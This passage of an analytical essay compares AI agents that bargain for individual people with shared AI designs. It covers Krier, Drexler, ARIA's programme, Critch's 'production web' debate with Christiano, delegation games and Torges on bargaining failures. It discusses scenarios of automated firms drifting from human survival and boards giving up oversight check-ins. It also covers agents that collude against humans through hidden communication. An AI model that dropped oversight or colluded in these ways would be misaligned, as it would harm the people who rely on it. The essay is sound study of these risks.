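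Krier's story stops at that demand. To continue it, suppose the extra emissions cost the residents $300 each on average, or $3 million in all, and the extra output is worth $5 million to the factory. The coalition asks for $4 million. The factory's agent looks for a cheaper option but finds only a filter that would prevent the extra emissions for $4.5 million, so it pays the residents. Each resident gets $400, and the factory gains $1 million. If the filter cost $3.5 million, the factory would buy it, and the residents would get no money but would avoid the extra pollution. If the coalition had asked for $6 million and refused to take less, both sides would have lost the gains from a deal.

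An equal split also hides differences among the residents. Someone with bad lungs may need $5,000 to be better off with the deal, so $400 would leave her worse off. To keep participation voluntary, the coalition would have to pay her more. A healthy resident then has a reason to claim bad lungs too. For such cases, Krier proposes a bargaining club whose members each privately state the least they would accept.

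Krier offers the coalition as an answer to the worry that bargaining favours the rich. He thinks a polluter is more likely to build in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even if the harm is greater in the favela, because the people there cannot organise. Agents would let them organise. But the residents would still be short of cash, and a loyal agent for someone who badly needs money will accept a low offer.

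Krier would therefore have agents bargain in two ways. Commercial matters such as delivery routes would depend on willingness to pay, while each person would have an equal vote on community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. But he later treats a developer's ugly building in a residential neighbourhood as "a simple matter of economics", to be settled by what the developer will pay the homeowners. Whoever decides which disputes are put to a vote and which are settled by payment would have great power over the results.

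The scheme is more convincing where a rule is crude because nobody can check people's needs. Krier's example is an airline that serves nuts to everyone. It cannot tell a life-threatening allergy from a mild one, and it fears thousands of unverifiable requests if it makes an exception. If passengers' agents could show how much each request mattered and arrange compensation, the airline could leave out nuts on some flights and serve them on others. Krier wants noise limits and electricity rates to adjust to changing conditions in the same way. He would keep basic property rights fixed, since nobody will invest if every right can be renegotiated at any time.

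### Earlier forms of the idea

OpenAI's founders held a version of this view ten years before Krier's essay. Their announcement, OpenAI (2015), set the goal of benefiting "humanity as a whole" and said that AI "should be an extension of individual human wills" and be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the last phrase at the time as "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website does not include "safely".

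In an interview that year, Sam Altman, one of the founders, said he preferred individual empowerment to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human" (quoted in Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI*). The founders did not explain what should happen when individual wills conflict, a gap Krier tries to fill with bargaining.

Another worry about many separate actors is that they will fight over the gains from AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued that very large gains would make fighting less attractive. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He set out the model in a 2024 article of the same title in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

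In the model, two actors each hold half of all resources, and each values them on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a small fortune is worth as much as doubling a large one. The table compares settling for half of a larger total with trying to seize 90% of it. The last column, which goes beyond Drexler's article, assumes an actor whose attempt fails keeps what it started with.

| Total resources | Gain from keeping half | Gain from taking 90% | Chance of success needed to make a grab worthwhile |
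|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.59 | Any |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.41 | 0.99 | Above 41% |
| 1,000 times as large | 6.91 | 7.50 | Above 92% |

If resources grow a thousandfold, sharing them gives an actor most of what it could hope to win by trying to seize them all, so even a small chance of failure makes the attempt not worth the risk. Drexler adds that a war could leave the loser far worse off than at the start.

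Drexler also says the argument holds only for actors who foresee the whole expansion and make what amounts to one decision about it, rather than a series of small ones. Bargains over a truck or a factory are small decisions, so the argument gives the parties no reason to be generous in them. It applies better to states and large companies deciding whether to race for control of AI. Even there, he concedes that the value people place on power over others remains a problem, since more resources cannot give everyone more such power.

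*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) updates a book that Duettmann published with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. In their chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the three reject aggregating everyone's preferences into one agent. They describe civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, in which people and institutions with different knowledge ask one another for things and cooperate when both sides gain, without anyone planning the whole. They would extend this framework to AI systems rather than replace it with one system that has the right goals.

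Their model is the United States Constitution. As they read it, its designers mainly wanted to avoid tyranny, so they gave each official limited powers and set institutions against one another rather than trying to write down what was best for everyone. The chapter calls the resulting friction "a feature, not a bug", whereas Krier wants to remove friction from bargaining. The two aims are compatible only if agents make deals easier without also making it easier to gain power over others.

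The Constitution is also an awkward precedent because it protected slavery for more than seventy years. Enslaved people had the most to gain from voluntary cooperation but were excluded from it, and people without agents could be excluded in the same way.

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann also argue that a state has a reason to attack first if it believes a rival will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world, even if such an AI is impossible. Yudkowsky thought that others would have less reason to fight over a project carried out on behalf of all humanity. That depends on whether rivals believe the project's stated purpose, and a government that saw another country building a world-ruling AI would have little reason to believe it.

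### An advocate for each person

The political argument for this design is that agents can bargain without anyone deciding how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, or how far to correct people's wishes before counting them. A shared AI needs someone to make both decisions. If Ana, Ben and Cem, the three residents who disagreed about the truck, all accept a deal, no one has to say whether Ana's relief is worth more than Ben's convenience. The *Gaming the Future* chapter praises systems that never have to reach agreement on any one thing, and a street where residents bargain through agents is close to such a system.

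The three residents would also keep their own advocates. If Ana's agent misreads her, she can correct or replace it without persuading anyone else. People who think of representation as a procedure want this kind of continuing say. Krier adds that millions of pairs of users and agents amount to a parallel experiment in which people can drop what works badly.

This argument is strongest where people disagree deeply about what is good but can live under different arrangements. Two families with incompatible religions can each have an agent that respects their own, and nobody has to rank the religions. The argument is weaker where everyone must live with one result, such as a climate policy. Agents could still bargain over the policy, but those who refused a deal would have to live with whatever happened without one.

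### The economists' version

Krier describes what he hopes agents will make possible. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, examines what people would use them for and how firms would respond. Few people enjoy watching software compare products, so demand for an agent depends on the result it gets. Some people will want better decisions than they would make alone, while others will accept equally good or slightly worse ones to save much effort. The second group matters for representation because an agent can succeed commercially while serving its principal's wishes only roughly.

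They expect agents to spread first where people already pay human agents, such as in property and recruitment, and they think principals who care about more things will be harder to represent. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about schools, safety, light, commuting time and many other things. Small errors in describing these preferences can add up.

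On the supply side, the chapter distinguishes a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user takes from one website to another, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform provides to its visitors much as a bowling alley rents out shoes. The platform's agent may work better there because it has access to more data, but it may also steer people towards what the platform wants to sell. Platforms can also restrict outside agents. Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents because switching will be very easy. The chapter gives reasons to doubt this, since a company that controls a marketplace can make switching difficult.

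Shahidi and colleagues also complicate Krier's hope that good agents will be cheap for everyone. He observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Software is cheap to copy, so agents should not cost as much as scarce human negotiators. But if more computing power improves the outcome of a negotiation, people with more at stake may pay for more of it. The economists expect the benefit of extra computing to diminish eventually, but they cannot say at what point.

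Agents would change bargaining. Human negotiators want to finish because their time is valuable, but an agent can hold many negotiations at once and could start looking in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. Agents could also make practical some market designs that economists have long admired, such as the deferred acceptance procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a job market, every applicant first applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. An employer can drop someone it has kept if a better applicant applies later, and the matches become final when there are no more rejections.

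At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. Applicants also gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. But people have to rank all the jobs, and nobody wants to rank 2,000. An agent could produce the ranking from a description of what its principal wants. A central procedure with a fixed rule would still do the matching, so this use of personal agents is less decentralised than Krier's street.

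The same fall in costs creates congestion. If an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, applicants will send out far more of them, and employers will find it harder to pick the right person. The market may then work worse than before, even if every applicant has a loyal agent. The chapter's remedies restore some of the cost. Social networks could charge people for each post, and Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets websites charge AI systems for reading their pages.

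Firms may also respond to better-informed shoppers with obfuscation, making their pricing more elaborate so that it is hard to compare. On the whole, the internet did not bring the prices of similar goods together, although many economists expected it to. An agent that tells a seller exactly what its principal wants may get her a better match, but it also gives the seller a better idea of how much she will pay, so the agent may hold some information back.

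Verifying identity is another difficulty. One person can create thousands of agents, so the factory's owner would want proof that the coalition's 10,000 agents stand for 10,000 people. The chapter considers digital identity cards. It also considers systems that prove someone is a unique human, including one based on iris scans, but notes that these would need mass adoption to make much difference.

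Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is an empirical question. They explicitly leave superintelligence aside. Their chapter compares markets with and without AI agents, so it gives no direct reason to prefer those markets to a very capable shared AI.

### An attempt to build it

In February 2026 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published a second version of its plan for the tools that such agents would need. The plan, by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco, cites Krier and *The Coasean Singularity?* and contrasts their vision of many agents with "an all-powerful, all-knowing AI". According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page, the programme has nearly £50 million in funding.

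The money supports open-source tools, fundamental research and an arena for testing agents against one another. Under the programme's plan, an agent would first turn a user's vague wishes into a precise policy on what it may reveal or agree to. It would then negotiate terms with the other side, choose or design a secure way to carry them out, and report back in a form the user can check.

One of the plan's examples is a loan application. At present, an applicant who shows a lender her financial history has to trust the lender to delete it. Under the plan, her agent would agree with the lender's agent on what the lender may keep and for how long, and cryptography would prove that the lender had kept to the terms. These cryptographic methods are still impractical for many purposes. Secure hardware can serve a similar purpose today, with weaker guarantees, and the plan suggests using it for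 less important transactions.

ARIA separates coordination from the problems of making agents intelligent and aligned, which it leaves mainly to industry. Obadia and Greco think progress on coordination is possible "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". Secure contracts would be useful with imperfect agents, but they cannot make an agent loyal. If the mother's agent has misunderstood how much she fears the fumes, cryptography will still enforce the wrong price.

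The arena is due to open in Britain in early 2027. Agents there will run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products, while some teams earn rewards for exposing the agents' weaknesses. The plan is to score agents on finishing their tasks and respecting security limits, such as not leaking private data. This could show whether agents can keep agreements with strangers who are trying to cheat them, but it won't show whether those agreements are good for people who aren't party to them.

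### What bargaining cannot settle

Agents cannot settle which rights people start with, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet, so Krier leaves these questions to collective choice. In his example, a poor farmer may sell a rich factory the right to pollute because he needs cash immediately, even if the harm from the pollution exceeds the factory's gain. People also tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it, so the first allocation is hard to undo. Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct this tendency or represent it faithfully.

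Krier would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and change them through democratic politics. People would still have to choose these rights collectively, which qualifies the claim that no one has to define the good of humanity. That choice is often much smaller than the one a shared AI would need, since a town can set a right to quiet after eleven at night without ranking everyone's welfare. But allocating rights to emit carbon or use the sea could decide much of who ends up rich, and there is no world legislature to do it. Krier calls even national democratic systems slow and captured, though he hopes agents will improve them.

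The state must also enforce contracts. If the delivery firm agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, the mother needs a court. Krier also raises a harder problem, taken from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A ruler can promise to respect the residents' rights and break the promise next year, and no higher court can hold the ruler to it. Krier replies that public prices would make the theft visible and that automated audits would make corruption riskier. Visibility helps when voters or judges can act on what they see, but it helps much less when the government has stopped answering to them.

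Finally, Krier accepts that some threats cannot be priced. Someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen isn't looking for a deal, and no one could compensate the victims of a pandemic. He makes the state responsible for preventing such acts and forbidding agents to assist them, which requires the state to find out about them. ARIA's plan lists hidden communication as one of agents' new abilities, and warns that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against humans. The privacy that lets a mother post a price without revealing her daughter's asthma could also help someone conceal an order for a pathogen. Krier does not say how far the state may look into what agents arrange.

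## The case that loyal agents can still fail together

Supporters of personal agents expect most disputes to end in deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Critch and several other researchers doubt that loyal agents will reliably reach such deals. They think that even if every agent serves its own principal faithfully, all the principals could end up much worse off than necessary.

### The production web

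Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system causing it. In the main story, software companies sell an AI tool that does the work of managers. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all firms adopt it. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Together they supply materials, construct buildings, run utilities and make almost any product, and eventually they need nothing from outside the group. Critch calls these firms the "production web".

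The firms sell goods so cheaply that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. They switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators few records to audit. Even their boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or only keep them content. By the time people are sure the firms' aims have drifted from human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

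Critch retells the story with different details. In one version the firms automate their engineers before their managers. In another the banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that reaches the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to leave the group. Critch therefore doubts that aligning or shutting down any one system would stop the production web. He would also try to reduce the competitive pressure on all the firms.

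In a shorter story about war, two countries each set up an AI system to detect attacks and retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but Critch thinks the practice of deterring threats with threats is also a cause.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the story does not fit loyal agents. He asked why a firm loyal to its shareholders would pursue production for its own sake. Such a firm could automate, trade and grow as fast as any other, then spend the proceeds on whatever the shareholders wanted. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it does to secure electricity. An automated chief executive that saw disaster coming would explain this to the board and try to reach an agreement with the other firms, since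 the outcome is bad for all of them. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story are misaligned, because they know they could do much better for their principals and don't care.

Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control step by step. At first the automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board does this while wishing the others would stop, but they never agree to stop together. Critch mentions antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, as one obstacle. He also treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "nearly aligned" up to "aligned", since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically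 zero.

Christiano was not persuaded. He considered a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a standard case of misalignment. He also thought that serving people puts a firm at very little competitive disadvantage. He estimated that if one person saved and invested 95% of their income and everyone else 99%, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000 times larger. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

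Critch then moved from firms to cultures. Within one country, a faction that cares only about efficiency might grow too slowly to alarm anyone. It would give its country an advantage, so rival countries would start to tolerate similar factions. Critch expected these factions to cooperate with one another more easily than the countries do, because their aims are simpler than those of the societies around them. Christiano asked for a concrete example, objecting that an American manufacturer that shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition should eliminate such firms. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But firms loyal to their shareholders could make the same bargain.

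Carl Shulman, who also took part, argued that governments would step in. A handful of countries hold most of the world's economic and military power, and loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. He thought these countries were few enough to bargain successfully. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology and that humanity would die out this century as a result. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3%.

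The exchange ended without agreement. Critch planned a new post on the confusions it had revealed, and he and Christiano left open how alignment research affects when companies release their systems. They had moved closer on other points. Critch agreed that the story would lose most of its plausibility if either alignment or coordination were much better, and Christiano agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

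Christiano is more convincing than Critch about the production web, because Critch doesn't fully explain why loyal agents that foresaw extinction would fail to warn anyone. But Christiano's concession allows a narrower claim, that loyal agents may all see a better outcome and still be unable to agree on it.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood formalize this claim in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents, which measures how well they achieve their own aims, and another for the principals. The model separates four properties.

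| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best possible response to the others |
| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another |
| Collective capability | How well the agents work together despite their differences |

Individual alignment is 1 if the agent and the principal have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. The model first puts both sets of preferences on a common scale, so a change of units makes no difference. Individual capability also runs from 0 to 1, where 0 is the agent's worst response to the other agents and 1 is its best. If the worst response would earn the agent 0 and the best would earn it 10, an agent that earns 8 has a capability of 0.8.

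In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a road along the beach, and both lose time if they choose the same one. The cars aim only at speed and comfort, so each does better on the motorway whatever the other does. Both take it, and their passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. But the first passenger likes the beach. Making her car loyal to her preferences would be enough to solve the problem, because it would take the beach road and the passengers would get 4 and 6, the best total available.

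It does not always work so well. Suppose two of Critch's boards each let their agent decide whether to stop for check-ins. The payoffs below are invented and in millions of pounds, with the first board's listed first.

| | Second agent keeps check-ins | Second agent drops them |
|---|---|---|
| First agent keeps check-ins | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| First agent drops them | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

A loyal agent earns its board £1 million more by dropping the check-ins, whatever the other agent does. So both agents drop them, and each board gets £1 million when it could have had £99 million, even though both agents are perfectly loyal and neither has made a mistake. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither agent could do better by changing its own choice alone. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such a game can come arbitrarily close to the full gap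 between the worst conceivable result and the ideal one. In this table, the loss is 98% of that gap.

The table leaves out the option of a contract, which Christiano would expect the agents to sign. If both could bind themselves to keep the check-ins, both would sign, and each board would gain £98 million. The example therefore applies only to agents that cannot make binding promises, perhaps because neither can see whether the other keeps its word, or because the law forbids the deal.

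The four properties limit the welfare that principals can get, which Sourbut and colleagues measure by the average payoff. In the driving example, each car would ideally be alone on the motorway and get 6, but they cannot both be alone there, and the best average they can achieve is 4. Collective alignment closes this gap between the ideal and the achievable, because agents with identical preferences all want the same outcome.

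The other properties determine how far the principals fall short of what is achievable. In a simplified version of the reasoning, suppose the agents' average payoff never differs from the principals' average by more than *d*, and the agents end up *e* below their own best average. The principals then end up at most *e* + 2*d* below their best average, because the agents may overrate the outcome they chose by up to *d* and underrate a better one by up to another *d*. If every agent is perfectly loyal, *d* is zero, and any remaining loss comes from the agents' failure to cooperate. In the game between the boards, *e* is 98.

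### Two fair rules and no deal

Binding contracts remove the trap in that game, but the agents still have to agree on which contract to sign. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that this choice can be enough to prevent a deal. His example is the Cuban missile crisis. Both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred complete surrender to it, yet they came close to fighting one.

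Suppose two agents, A and B, must agree on plan X or plan Y for dividing a territory. If they insist on different plans, neither gets anything. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B insists on X | B insists on Y |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on X | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A insists on Y | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both plans are Pareto-optimal, and each is defensible. Plan X has the larger total gain, 7 against 6. It also wins under Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two gains, 10 against 9. Plan Y wins under a rule that favours equal gains, or one that favours whichever party gains less. If A's developers have given it a rule that favours X, and B's developers have given it one that favours Y, each agent will insist on the plan it regards as fair, and both principals will get nothing.

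Each agent might instead try to guess what the other will do. Besides the two agreements, the game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random. A chooses X 60% of the time and B chooses it 37.5% of the time. They fail to agree in 52.5% of cases, and their average payoffs are about 1.9 for A and 1.2 for B. Each would do better if they agreed on the plan it likes less.

Torges argues that an agent can have reason to refuse 2 even when the alternative is 0, because an agent known to accept anything will receive only bad offers. A commitment to refuse unfair offers protects it from exploitation, and an AI system could pick up such a commitment by imitating people or by training against other systems. The commitment works well as long as the other side has a similar idea of fairness.

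People from different cultures also differ in what they consider a fair split. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Torges cites a study by Henrich and colleagues in which the average offer from students at Western universities was usually 42% to 48%. Across fifteen small-scale societies, the average offer ranged from 25% to 57%. Someone who grew up where offering a quarter is normal could easily offend someone who expects half. Most studies in which people from different cultures play each other have found less cooperation than when people play within their own culture, but Torges considers this weak evidence because people may simply distrust strangers.

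He expects similar trouble between AI systems whose developers train them separately. During training, a system gets less reward when it fails to reach agreements, so it learns to reach them with its training partners. It may do much worse with a system that trained with different partners.

### Different starting beliefs

Agents can also fail because they disagree about each other. When parties have private information, the usual theory of bargaining assumes that each knows the others' priors, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing new evidence. This assumption may not hold for agents that were developed separately.

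Suppose country A threatens to attack unless country B gives up some territory. B values the territory at 4 and would lose 10 in a war, so it should give way only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40%. A's agent assumes that B's agent puts the chance at 60%, so it expects to win the territory without a fight. It makes the threat and commits itself to carrying it out. B's agent actually puts the chance at 20%, because most of the threats it met in training were bluffs. It refuses, and the war begins even though both agents reasoned correctly from what they believed.

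Experience would normally correct such mistakes, and two agents that deal with each other every day may soon learn when the other is bluffing. Torges doubts that this always works, because an agent's past behaviour often fits several theories about what it will do next. A very destructive war would also leave little chance to learn from it.

### Why greater intelligence need not help

Future AI agents may be far better negotiators than people and still fail to cooperate. A common reply to Critch was that if loyal agents need better ways to cooperate, they can invent them, but Torges thinks that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might have failed. To choose between plan X and plan Y, the agents need a rule for dividing gains, and there are several reasonable rules. Smarter agents could calculate what each rule implies, but that would not tell them which one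 to adopt.

A and B could first try to agree on a rule, such as tossing a coin between X and Y, which would give A an average of 4 and B an average of 2.5. But B might demand odds that made up for its smaller payoff, and A might object to tossing a coin at all when X has the larger total. Any rule for choosing the rule also favours someone, so they would have the same dispute over how to choose.

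Torges grants that many advanced systems may be reasonable enough to look for principles both sides can accept. That seems plausible, especially for systems that learned about fairness from the same human writing. But he argues that nothing in their training guarantees this, and that developers may have built in a firm position before the systems can question it.

He would therefore rather have the developers settle the matter in advance. It helps that they know less. If neither developer can tell whether its system will end up in A's position or B's, plan X is worth 3.5 to each on average and plan Y is worth 3, so both would choose X. Negotiators who don't know exactly what they could win also spend more time looking for good deals and less time fighting over shares. People also tend to fear a catastrophe more than they value a slightly larger share of an enormous gain. Torges thinks AI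 systems are less likely to have this bias, which could make them harder bargainers when the stakes are very high.

### One joint system or several compatible ones

Torges considers two kinds of agreement between developers. They could keep their systems separate but make them compatible, for instance by using similar rewards and training environments or by giving the people who train them the same instructions about bargaining. Or they could build one system together, through a shared project or a full merger.

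He tends to favour the joint system. If every developer takes part, no AI systems are left to bargain with one another. Developers would also find it harder to back out of the agreement and have less reason to race each other. But they would have to decide what the joint system should do when they disagree, which brings back the difficulties of combining preferences. A joint system would also not be a shared AI in the full sense. It would settle conflicts among its developers, but it would represent the rest of humanity only if the developers chose to include them.

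Torges nevertheless sees some reason to expect developers to choose compatible systems, mainly because of transaction costs. Once two systems follow the same convention, the agreement needs little enforcement because neither developer gains by abandoning it, just as a driver gains nothing by switching to the other side of the road. A joint project, by contrast, needs managers, procedures and a way of merging two teams, and the cost rises quickly as more developers join. He knows of no case in which organisations merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem. They have usually agreed on technical standards instead.

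He calls this argument only weakly suggestive. If there were only a few private developers and they understood the stakes, he would be surprised if the cost of merging deterred them. He is more pessimistic about national projects, since rival governments may be reluctant to join forces whatever the savings.

Developers might also solve the problem without having heard of it. They could adjust their early products after seeing them interact badly, or all buy the same bargaining software because it works best. Torges does not want to rely on this, so he suggests tournaments in which systems from different laboratories interact before release. Developers could then discover bad combinations while failures still do little harm.

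### Agents tougher than their principals

Agreements of this kind assume that developers or users want their agents to get along, but they may have a reason not to. Suppose a buyer values a used van at £10,000 and its owner would sell for as little as £4,000. Their agents can see each other's limits and always settle halfway between them. Given these limits, loyal agents agree on £7,000, and each principal gains £3,000. If the buyer gives his agent a limit of £8,000 instead, the price drops to £6,000 and he gains £4,000. The owner has the same incentive to give her agent a higher minimum. If she sets it at £7,500 and the buyer lowers his limit to £6,500, the agents find no acceptable price and the principals lose their combined gain of £6,000.

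Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh call this a preference selection game. The principals first choose their agents' preferences, and the agents then bargain. Each principal gains by making its agent tougher than the principal is, but when they all do so, they destroy the surplus they were trying to win. Economists have long studied related cases, called strategic delegation, such as a firm that hires an unusually aggressive manager to intimidate its rivals.

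An invented model shows how large the loss can be. Two principals have £100 to divide, and each chooses how tough its agent will be. The agents share the money in proportion to their toughness, but every point of toughness adds one percentage point to the chance that the talks collapse. If both principals choose 1, each can expect £49. But if one chooses 9 instead, it can expect £81, because it has a 90% chance of getting 90% of the money. The incentive to become tougher disappears only when both reach 25, where the talks collapse half the time and each principal can expect £25. With ten principals, the same calculation gives a 90% chance of collapse.

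In this failure, unlike those in the earlier games, the agents don't have the same preferences as their principals. A buyer willing to pay £9,000 for the van has chosen an agent that would refuse. He did so in his own interest, so it is hard to say whether the agent is loyal. Sourbut and colleagues would count this difference in preferences as a lack of individual alignment, and their paper does not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agent.

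The strategy works only if the other side believes that the principal won't relent. If the owner knows that the buyer reviews every failed negotiation and can raise his agent's limit, she can wait for him to raise it. Close supervision by principals might therefore reduce the damage, but it would take up some of the time that agents were meant to save.

### Threats and commitment races

A principal who gives an agent a fixed limit is making a commitment, and commitments are most valuable to whoever makes them first. In the game about territory, if A first proves that it will accept only plan X, B does best to accept X, and the same is true of A if B first commits to plan Y. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the other, and one that pauses to learn more about its opponent may lose the plan it prefers. Researchers call this a commitment race. If A commits to X and B commits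 to Y at almost the same moment, neither can accept the other's plan, and both get nothing.

AI systems could make these races more dangerous because they act quickly and may be able to prove their commitments, for instance by showing each other their code. Provable commitments also make some agreements easier. Torges applies this kind of game to developers and notes that a clear leader makes agreement likely, because the others do best by adapting to its choice. The danger is greatest in a close race, where everyone commits before seeing what the others have done. Repeating the game does not always help, because a party may turn down a good deal now in the hope of better terms later.

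Threats are a more hostile use of commitment. Suppose a criminal's agent threatens to publish a family's medical records unless they pay £500. Publishing would bring the criminal nothing, so the threat is credible only if his agent has committed itself to carrying it out. The family's agent is vulnerable to the threat because it is loyal, and so cares about the records as the family does.

The family could tell its agent never to pay. This works if criminals know about the policy before they make any commitments, since they then can't profit from a threat. But a criminal who doesn't believe the policy, or whose agent has already committed itself, will publish the records. More generally, refusing to give in is a good policy if it prevents threats, but it does great harm if people make them anyway.

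### Remedies and their limits

One proposed remedy is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something its principal doesn't care about but the agent treats as important. The family could tell its agent to treat threats against a worthless file exactly like threats against the medical records. If criminals threaten the file instead, the agent will pay just as often as before, so they lose nothing by switching. But when the agent refuses and a criminal carries out his threat, the family loses only a worthless file and its medical records stay private.

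The surrogate goal would not save the family the £500 when the agent pays. It also works only if the criminal knows about it and believes that the agent really acts on it. He may suspect that the family will overrule the agent when only a worthless file is at stake. The file must also be no easier to threaten than the records, or criminals will make more threats. And the surrogate goal offers no protection against someone who simply wants to hurt the family.

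A safe Pareto improvement extends the same idea to everyone in a conflict. The principals change their agents' instructions so that, however the agents would otherwise have bargained, no principal is worse off and some may be better off. For example, two countries whose agents might go to war over a territory could agree to replace the war with a lottery that has the same odds of victory. The principals don't need to agree on a fair division beforehand, because the new instructions don't change any side's bargaining position.

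It is difficult to stop the agents from taking advantage of the milder conflict. Suppose a mismatch between plans X and Y now gives each side 1 instead of 0. If A and B keep choosing at random with the same odds, their average payoffs rise from about 1.9 and 1.2 to 2.4 and 1.7. But because disagreement is now less harmful, agents that reconsider their choices will insist on their favourite plans more often. Mismatches then rise from 52.5% to about 55.6% of cases, and part of the benefit is lost. Both sides still gain overall in this game, but in others, milder conflict could become so much more frequent that they don't. The agents therefore have to behave as though the old conflict were still possible, and each side needs a way to check that the other's agent does so.

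Agreed bargaining rules deal with the disagreement more directly. Torges suggests that developers could choose a social welfare function for their systems to maximise together, and a way to detect and punish any system that departs from it. They could also agree on a procedure for high-stakes negotiations, in which the agents first combine their accounts of the situation and then apply a solution their developers chose in advance. With such a rule, the agents in the territory game would both choose X or both choose Y.

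The developers still have to choose between rules that favour different parties, and the choice gets harder as they learn which side they are on. Even under a rule that everyone accepts, each party can try to change what happens if there is no deal, which usually changes its share. A rule also covers only the systems whose developers have agreed to it. Torges suggests that standards bodies could host the negotiations and that researchers could propose an obvious default, because parties often settle on whichever solution stands out.

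### Evidence from AI systems

Some of these failures have appeared in experiments. Torges cites 2021 work by Stastny and colleagues in which the same training procedure produced systems with incompatible bargaining rules because they started from different random settings. If this can happen within one training procedure, separate laboratories can hardly count on their systems being compatible by luck.

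*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report led by Lewis Hammond, includes an experiment in which two AI drivers trained on different countries' road conventions had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They usually failed, while models without this training rarely did. The drivers had the same goal, so the result supports the worry that agents trained separately may fail to coordinate. However, a common traffic rule would have solved the problem, and the experiment does not test whether agents with opposed interests can agree on a fair division.

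In another 2025 experiment, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, language models played a public goods game, where each player is tempted to rely on the others' contributions, like the households that wanted an air filter at the depot. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, had trouble cooperating, whereas some models not trained to do this cooperated consistently. This fits Torges's view that skill at reasoning doesn't by itself produce agreement. But these models date from 2024 and were playing for points, so the result is a poor guide to Christiano's case, in which capable agents can foresee a catastrophe for their own principals.

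## The case for designs between one agent and many

Some designs fall between many independent agents and a single AI for everyone, with people sharing some things and keeping others separate. They may share only a set of prohibitions, or they may share the agent itself. Krier argues for personal agents but does not think an agent should do whatever its user wants. Critch, who fears what loyal agents could do together, has worked out how several parties might share an agent.

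### Personal agents inside shared limits

Krier describes the limits on a personal agent as nested layers, like Russian dolls. The outermost layer is the law, which bars an agent from helping its user commit fraud, attack a hospital's computers or buy materials for a bioweapon. Within the law, each company that provides agents sets its own terms. It may bar them from discussing subjects it considers harmful to its brand, and a user who finds this too restrictive can go to a competitor. The user decides everything else. She can adjust the agent to her own values, and she controls the profile it builds of her.

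In the diesel truck example, the law might forbid the mother's agent from sending false pollution readings to the firm, and her provider might bar its agents from trading in medical data. Within those limits, her agent would get her the best deal it could.

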